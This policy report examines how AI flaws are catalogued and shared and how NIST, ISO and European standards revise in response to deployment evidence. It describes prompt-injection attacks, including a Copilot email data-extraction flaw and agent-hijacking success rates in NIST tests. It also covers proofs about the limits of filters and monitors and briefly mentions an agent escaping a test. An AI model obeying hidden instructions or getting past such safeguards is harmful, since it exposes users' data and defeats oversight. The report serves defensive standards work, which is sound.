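| Who can repair it? | The program's maker | The developer, the deployer or the supplier of a connected tool |
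| What is the repair? | An update | More training, a filter or less access, and the weakness may remain |

The last row, which records whether the flaw is fixed, is the hardest to fill in. Suppose extra training cuts the success rate of a hidden instruction from 20% to 1%. A developer might reasonably call that a repair, but if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a criminal who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Either "yes" or "no" would mislead a hospital reading the record. To be useful, the record would have to give the success rate and describe how the developer measured it.

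CISA's catalogue is similarly limited because it includes a flaw only if the flaw has a CVE number, there is evidence of exploitation, and users have a clear action to take. A model weakness that attackers exploit every day might still not qualify, because it has no CVE number and no update fixes it.

Some AI flaws do fit the CVE system. In June 2025 Microsoft published a CVE record for a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an email with hidden instructions, a technique called prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. A CVE record suited this flaw because it was in one company's product, although prompt injection can affect every language model.

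This suggests that CVE numbers could cover flaws in particular AI products, where the "clear action" could be to remove an agent's access to email until the supplier has made changes. General weaknesses of models need a different kind of catalogue, which describes each type of attack, the conditions under which it works and the defences that reduce it. MITRE already maintains one, called ATLAS.

### Channels for AI

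Several organisations have set up or proposed ways to share information about AI failures. They differ mostly in who can see the information.

| Channel | Who contributes | What they share | Who sees it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Any organisation | Attacks on AI systems and failures in use | A trusted group, without names | Launched October 2024 |
| Frontier Model Forum's agreement | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities of models | Members | Announced March 2025 |
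| CISA's AI playbook | Developers, suppliers and users of AI | Incidents and vulnerabilities | CISA and its partners | Published January 2025 |
| Singapore's pilot | Participating countries | Serious incidents and near-misses | Participating countries | Proposed October 2026 |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has the best chance of avoiding free-riding because it is small enough for each member to notice when another takes information and gives none. Members also benefit from sharing because a method that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. But a hospital or a smaller developer cannot read what the members tell each other. The public cannot judge how much they share either, so the existence of their information-sharing agreement is poor evidence that it works.

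MITRE's channel is open to more organisations, and because it is linked to ATLAS, one company's report can become a public description of an attack. But it depends on organisations choosing to report, and they have the same reasons to stay silent as the banks in the example.

CISA (2025) describes its playbook as a set of voluntary processes for sharing information. The playbook explains what to send and to whom, which helps companies that have never shared before. But it doesn't give them a reason to share, and it relies on an agency that has been issuing fewer alerts, according to Daniel. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group around Nvidia, announced plans for another channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would carry information on threats involving agents (Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Each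 new channel adds some risk that two companies will report the same attack in different places and nobody will connect the reports.

Singapore's proposal is the only one of these that starts with governments in several countries. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made it on 28 October at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and what to report about each, then find a secure way to exchange the reports. Wong cited aviation as a model and wanted to include near-misses that existing reporting rules don't cover, including those that users of AI models encounter.

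Starting with a few willing countries is a good idea because they can find out whether the categories work before anyone writes a treaty. They wouldn't have to invent all the categories, since the American agencies had published definitions of a control incident and a near-miss 12 days earlier. Keeping reports confidential will be harder. A journalist in another country might be able to obtain a report that American law protects from disclosure, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped from its test would interest spies as well as safety engineers. The countries could begin with incidents that developers have already made public, which would test the categories without exposing secrets.

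## How does evidence from deployment change a standard?

Evidence from real use changes security standards slowly, and outsiders can rarely see which evidence led to a change. For example, some attacks on AI systems hide instructions in emails and web pages. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems first covered these about ten months after researchers described them in detail. An edition focused on agents, which these attacks endanger most, took almost three more years and was still a draft in early December 2026.

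### The steps of a NIST revision

NIST follows much the same steps for a new text as for a new edition. The Cyber AI Profile had reached the fifth of these six by late 2026:

1. **Opening questions.** NIST publishes a request for information or a short concept paper. For the profile, it posted a concept paper before a workshop on 3 April 2025.
2. **Workshops.** People at that workshop identified critical topics, and smaller working sessions refined the priorities over the summer.
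3. **Public draft.** NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025.
4. **Comments.** Anyone could comment in writing. At a second workshop, according to slides from NIST (2026), participants also shared what they had learned about putting the profile into practice.
5. **Reworking.** NIST's staff sort the comments and decide what to change. Before a session on 28 April 2026, NIST (2026) sent participants an essay that took up two topics from the feedback and proposed changes.
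6. **Final text.** NIST publishes it, and starts on the next edition when it sees a need.

If a hospital's AI assistant obeyed a hidden instruction, the hospital could describe the failure at any of the first four steps. NIST's staff would then decide whether to change the text. No rule sets how much evidence they need, so they can revise the text after one convincing case or leave it unchanged after fifty. Federal agencies must respond to significant comments when they write binding regulations, but NIST doesn't have to when it writes guidelines.

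Within five years of publishing a standard, ISO has its national member bodies vote on whether to keep, revise or withdraw it. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, so its vote is due by the end of 2028. A committee can start this review earlier if enough members want to.

European standards also get a review within five years, and a harmonised standard can lose its legal effect sooner. If a member state or the European Parliament thinks a standard falls short of the law, it can object formally, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. For example, if attackers kept hijacking recruitment software that met the standard, a regulator who saw the incident reports could ask its government to object. But withdrawing the citation only removes the presumption of conformity, and the committee would still have to write a better standard.

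| | NIST | ISO/IEC | European harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a revision | NIST's decision, or an order from the administration | A vote within five years, or an earlier proposal | The same, or a new request from the Commission |
| How a hospital's experience gets in | Directly, by comment or workshop | Through its national body | Through its national body, or through a regulator and government |
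| Who decides whether it counts | NIST's staff | National bodies | National bodies on the text; the Commission on its legal effect |
| Who learns the reasons | The public, sometimes | Mainly committee members | The public, for decisions on formal objections |

NIST is the easiest of the three for a hospital to reach, though it has the most freedom to ignore what the hospital tells it.

### One attack in successive editions

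On 23 February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues published the first detailed account of indirect prompt injection, which reaches a model through an email or web page.

NIST's taxonomy is older than that. NIST released the first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), in October 2019 and took comments until the end of January 2020. It never finished that version, and issued a new draft on 8 March 2023, only 13 days after Greshake's account.

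| Event | Date | Time since the first detailed account |
|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues describe the attack | 23 February 2023 | – |
| The "2023" edition covers it | 4 January 2024 | 10 months |
| NIST approves the 2025 edition, with two paragraphs on agents | 20 March 2025 | 25 months |
| NIST publishes a draft focused on agents | 9 November 2026 | 44 months |
| Comments on that draft close | 18 December 2026 | Almost 46 months |

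Ten months is a reasonable delay for a reference work. NIST was probably helped by already having a draft in progress when the attack became known, so it could add a section without starting a new edition. Covering agents took much longer. Hamin and five co-authors gave indirect prompt injection about four pages in the 2025 edition, but wrote that research on the security of agents was "still in its early stages". Their main advice to designers, which has held up well, was to assume that an attack can succeed if the model reads untrusted material, and to limit what the model can do.

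Little of the evidence in those four pages came from deployed systems. They list ten attack techniques and cite the same research paper for seven of them. Most of the examples are researchers' demonstrations. The 2025 edition lists its sources as published literature, conversations with experts and the writers' own research, and NIST (2026) lists the same three for the November draft. The experts may have seen real incidents, but a failure at a hospital will normally reach the taxonomy only if somebody writes a paper about it, which favours attacks that researchers find interesting.

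Even small corrections can wait for the next edition. NIST fixed the writers' affiliations within two weeks of approving the 2025 edition. But on 3 June 2025, it posted a note on that edition's web page about an error in the index of attacks and left the correction for a future revision. The next draft appeared 17 months later.

The 2023 edition took ten months to go from draft to final. At the same pace, the agent edition would appear in September 2027, about four and a half years after Greshake's account. NIST can move faster when it only gives advice. NIST, NSA and CISA issued their key practices about three months after the Hugging Face breach.

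### What NIST asked about agents in 2026

NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* on 8 January 2026, with responses due by 9 March. NIST asked about threats to agents, how to reduce and measure them, and how to limit and monitor what a deployed agent can reach.

Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, count more than 80 substantive answers. Their list, compiled for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, names about 70 organisations, mostly technology companies, consultancies and trade associations, along with some universities and think tanks. JPMorgan Chase and two banking associations answered, but the list contains no hospital, school or electricity company. Some may be among the submissions that Wallsten and Lam left out, but the organisations that would suffer from a hijacked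 agent answered in much smaller numbers than those that sell agents or protection for them.

The answers agreed on a good deal:

- **No new framework.** The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing texts, for example with overlays for agents.
- **A barrier outside the model.** Several companies wanted at least one fixed control that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Two think tanks cited research in which adaptive attacks got past defences more than 90% of the time.
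- **Identity.** Many wanted each agent to have its own credentials and limited permissions, which its owner could cancel quickly.
- **Better definitions of an incident.** Anthropic and Microsoft both pointed out that existing federal definitions don't fit an agent that has permission to use a system and then does harm with it.

Industry and research groups disagreed about how detailed NIST's guidance should be. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the trade group TechNet warned against "premature, overly prescriptive" requirements, and two banking groups wanted voluntary guidance with practical examples. The Computing Research Association (CRA, 2026) asked NIST to turn the vague idea of keeping a human in the loop into "specific, testable practices", such as who must approve code that an agent has written and how to measure whether that person's oversight is adequate. NIST could satisfy both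 sides, because a guideline can be both voluntary and very specific.

NIST published its own account in May, about ten weeks after the deadline. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that basic security principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters also wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation and help organisations share information.

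In April, NIST invited specialists in health care, finance and education to virtual workshops on what stopped them adopting AI. MeriTalk reported that the agency wanted examples of success as well as failure. In May, Stevie Bergman of NIST's AI centre told GovCIO Media that the agency could turn what it learned from such experts into papers and guidelines. NIST does not seem to have published any findings from the workshops.

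It is therefore hard to tell what the comments changed. In March, Anthropic and Microsoft asked for a better definition of an incident, and the October key practices contained one that fits their complaint. But the summer's breaches would have been reason enough to write it. Maia Hamin worked on both the summary of the answers and the November draft of the taxonomy, so at least one person working on the draft knew what the commenters had said. Commenters who want to know whether their arguments succeeded still have to compare documents and guess. NIST did better with the Cyber AI Profile, where participants could see the proposed response to their feedback before the next draft.

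### The June 2026 proof

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical argument that no fixed set of safeguards can protect an AI system against every prompt. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist who also works on the attack taxonomy, first presented the argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), and a journal published it in May 2026.

Vassilev treats safeguards as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it receives a proof that it can verify. In the main version, prompts can be as long as anyone likes and computing power is unlimited. The supply of forbidden prompts is also endless, because an attacker can always lengthen one with harmless words about the weather. The argument adapts one that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

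1. Choose a large number, n, and consider the statement "no program of n bits or fewer outputs this prompt".
2. There are only so many programs of that length, and each outputs at most one prompt. As there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
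4. This program is short, because it takes few bits to write down n. One million takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000, the total is about 10,020 bits, far below a million.
5. If the program ever found a prompt, a short program would have output something that no short program can output. So it never finds one, and the checker can never confirm the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

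Vassilev concludes that any policy will let some adversarial prompts through. A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite but too large to test in full.

#### What the proof leaves open

The truth that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is dangerous. A filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without proving anything about program length. A filter that refused every prompt would be useless, but it would let no attack through. The third step also has a difficulty, because its search has to tell forbidden prompts from permitted ones, and a program that could do that could serve as the filter. So getting from "some truth is unprovable" to "some attack will succeed" requires a further argument that the theorem does not supply.

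The conclusion may still be right in practice, since attackers have beaten many safeguards, but the evidence for that comes from tests and incidents.

A later result is more useful to people who write standards. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a model that can produce any text, a perfect output filter exists exactly when the rule is "decidable", meaning some program can always work out whether a given output breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do harm when run is not. A filter that blocked every such program would also have to block infinitely many harmless outputs.

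Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate, so it does not show that filters are ineffective. A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but only seven among the first million whole numbers.

They also find that a monitor can enforce some rules perfectly if it can inspect each of an agent's actions in advance and block any of them. For example, a payment system can easily enforce a rule that an assistant must never pay an invoice, whatever hidden instruction the assistant has read. This finding supports the companies that asked NIST for a barrier outside the model.

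#### From the proof to a policy

NIST uses Vassilev's result to argue for constant monitoring and updating instead of a "one and done" approach. Companies should employ people to look for new attacks, update their safeguards against each one they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, so defenders can try to find the weaknesses first. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than they are worth.

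The advice to update safeguards is sensible, but it rests more on economics than on Gödel's theorem. An updated set of safeguards is still a fixed set, so the theorem applies to it as much as to the old one. The theorem doesn't show that updates help, how often a company should make them, or when they stop being worth the money.

A developer can change a filter in a day, while NIST needs months or years to revise a document. A standard that listed known attack prompts would be out of date by the time it was published. A standard could instead require developers to search for new attacks every month and fix serious ones within, say, two weeks. An auditor can check the records of these searches and fixes, and the requirement would stay current as attacks changed.

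Amer and colleagues would also replace promises that a system will "never" do something with a tolerated error rate for a stated use and attacker. An invented example is "An expert attacker with 40 hours and no inside access shall succeed in no more than one attempt in 200." The right number would be debatable, but a buyer could test the claim.

### Tests as a second source of evidence

Tests can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. NIST (2026) told its advisory committee that its AI centre runs security evaluations that expose frontier models to new attacks. In one early set of results, published in January 2025, the best existing attack hijacked an agent in 11% of attempts, while the best new attack succeeded in 81%. When testers tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The model is now long out of date, but standards committees can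 still learn from these results that a test can make a weak system look safe if it uses only familiar attacks or tries each one once.

On 27 July 2026, NIST introduced a broader platform, the AI Technology Evaluation. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), it grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds. Private data makes the grades harder to inflate, but outsiders cannot check whether the questions are good. A model that performs well on ordinary tasks may still obey a hidden instruction, so the platform will help with security standards only if NIST uses it to test security.

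A committee also needs evidence from deployment to learn how often criminals try an attack, whether a tired nurse would notice it, and how much damage it does, because laboratory tests can't measure these things. NIST could use the same evidence to check its tests. If attackers hijacked high-scoring models as often as low-scoring ones, the test would be measuring the wrong thing. Jesse Dunietz of NIST told GovCIO Media that researchers are already examining how to assess evaluations themselves.

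### Whose experience is missing

A company with ten employees usually can't pay staff to answer NIST's questions the way a large company can. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST that guidance written for companies with the resources of a giant cloud provider could shut out small developers. Wallsten and Lam found that no other commenter directly raised the effect on competition.

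They doubt that any one company can capture the process now, because the filers sell and want different things. They worry more about agent identity, where several companies are promoting their own designs. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a naming system for agents based on them. Such a design may be good, but whichever one NIST chose would become the default and give its inventor a lasting advantage, even if the standard were voluntary.

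Confidentiality causes a different bias. Developers show NIST's AI centre things they would never put in a public comment, and incident reports to regulators are often confidential. NIST's writers may therefore know about a failure they cannot cite, and a committee at ISO or ETSI may not know about it at all. The public then cannot tell whether some changes followed a serious incident or a supplier's lobbying.

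Standards bodies also hear far more about failures than about successes, because nobody files a report when a filter stops an attack. An invented example shows how this can mislead a committee. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use AI assistants and most of them have installed a filter against hidden instructions:

| | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 800 | 200 |
| Incidents in a year | 16 | 10 |
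| Share with an incident | 2% | 5% |

Hospitals with the filter had incidents less than half as often as hospitals without it. But a committee that saw only the 26 incident reports would learn that 62% of the affected hospitals had the filter, and might drop it from the standard as useless. Careful hospitals may be more likely to install a filter, so the filter may not account for the whole difference, but the committee can't investigate this without data from hospitals that had no incidents. NIST was therefore right to ask in April for successful examples.

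### Revising more often without exhausting the users

More frequent revision would shorten the delays, but companies would have to pay to adapt each time. If 5,000 companies follow a standard and each spends $20,000 adapting to a new edition, the edition costs them $100 million and is worth having only if it prevents at least that much damage. An update that changed one test and cost each company $1,000 would need to prevent only $5 million in damage.

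This is a reason to move fast-changing details into a short annex. The main text might require a developer to test every agent against the attacks listed in the annex. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities already works this way, since the list changes often while the directive behind it can stay the same for years.

An annex that changes every few months would fit badly into American regulations, which normally have to name a fixed edition. A contract could instead require a supplier to meet each new version of the annex within 90 days, and let the supplier object if a change would be unusually expensive. The standards body would still need a way to remove old attacks from the annex, or the list would keep growing.

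Pilot sites could supply evidence that comments do not. Bergman mentioned pilots as one way for NIST to support particular sectors, and Pillsbury noted that the agency's project on agent identity may lead to a practical demonstration. For example, a few hospitals could try a draft requirement for six months and record how much staff time it took, how often it blocked legitimate work and how many test attacks it stopped.

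Pilots could not show how many real incidents a security requirement prevented. If 5% of hospitals had an incident each year and the requirement halved that, a study would need about 900 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pilots are much better suited to finding out whether a requirement is workable, which is what small organisations most need to know before they adopt it.

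The easiest remedy is to publish the reasons for each change. When NIST issued its 2024 edition of SP 800-171, the standard for defence suppliers, it released a detailed analysis of the changes. The contents page of the 2025 attack taxonomy lists nothing similar, although its writers thank commenters and call their suggestions essential. The security company Adversa AI published its own comparison of the 2023 and 2025 editions, *NIST AI 100-2 E2025 Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), 11 days after NIST approved the newer one.

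NIST could do this itself with a table that lists each important change, the kind of evidence behind it and the main objection to it. An entry could read "added after confidential incident reports from more than one developer" without identifying anyone. The table should also include the important suggestions that NIST rejected, so that a hospital that described a failure could find out why the text stayed the same.
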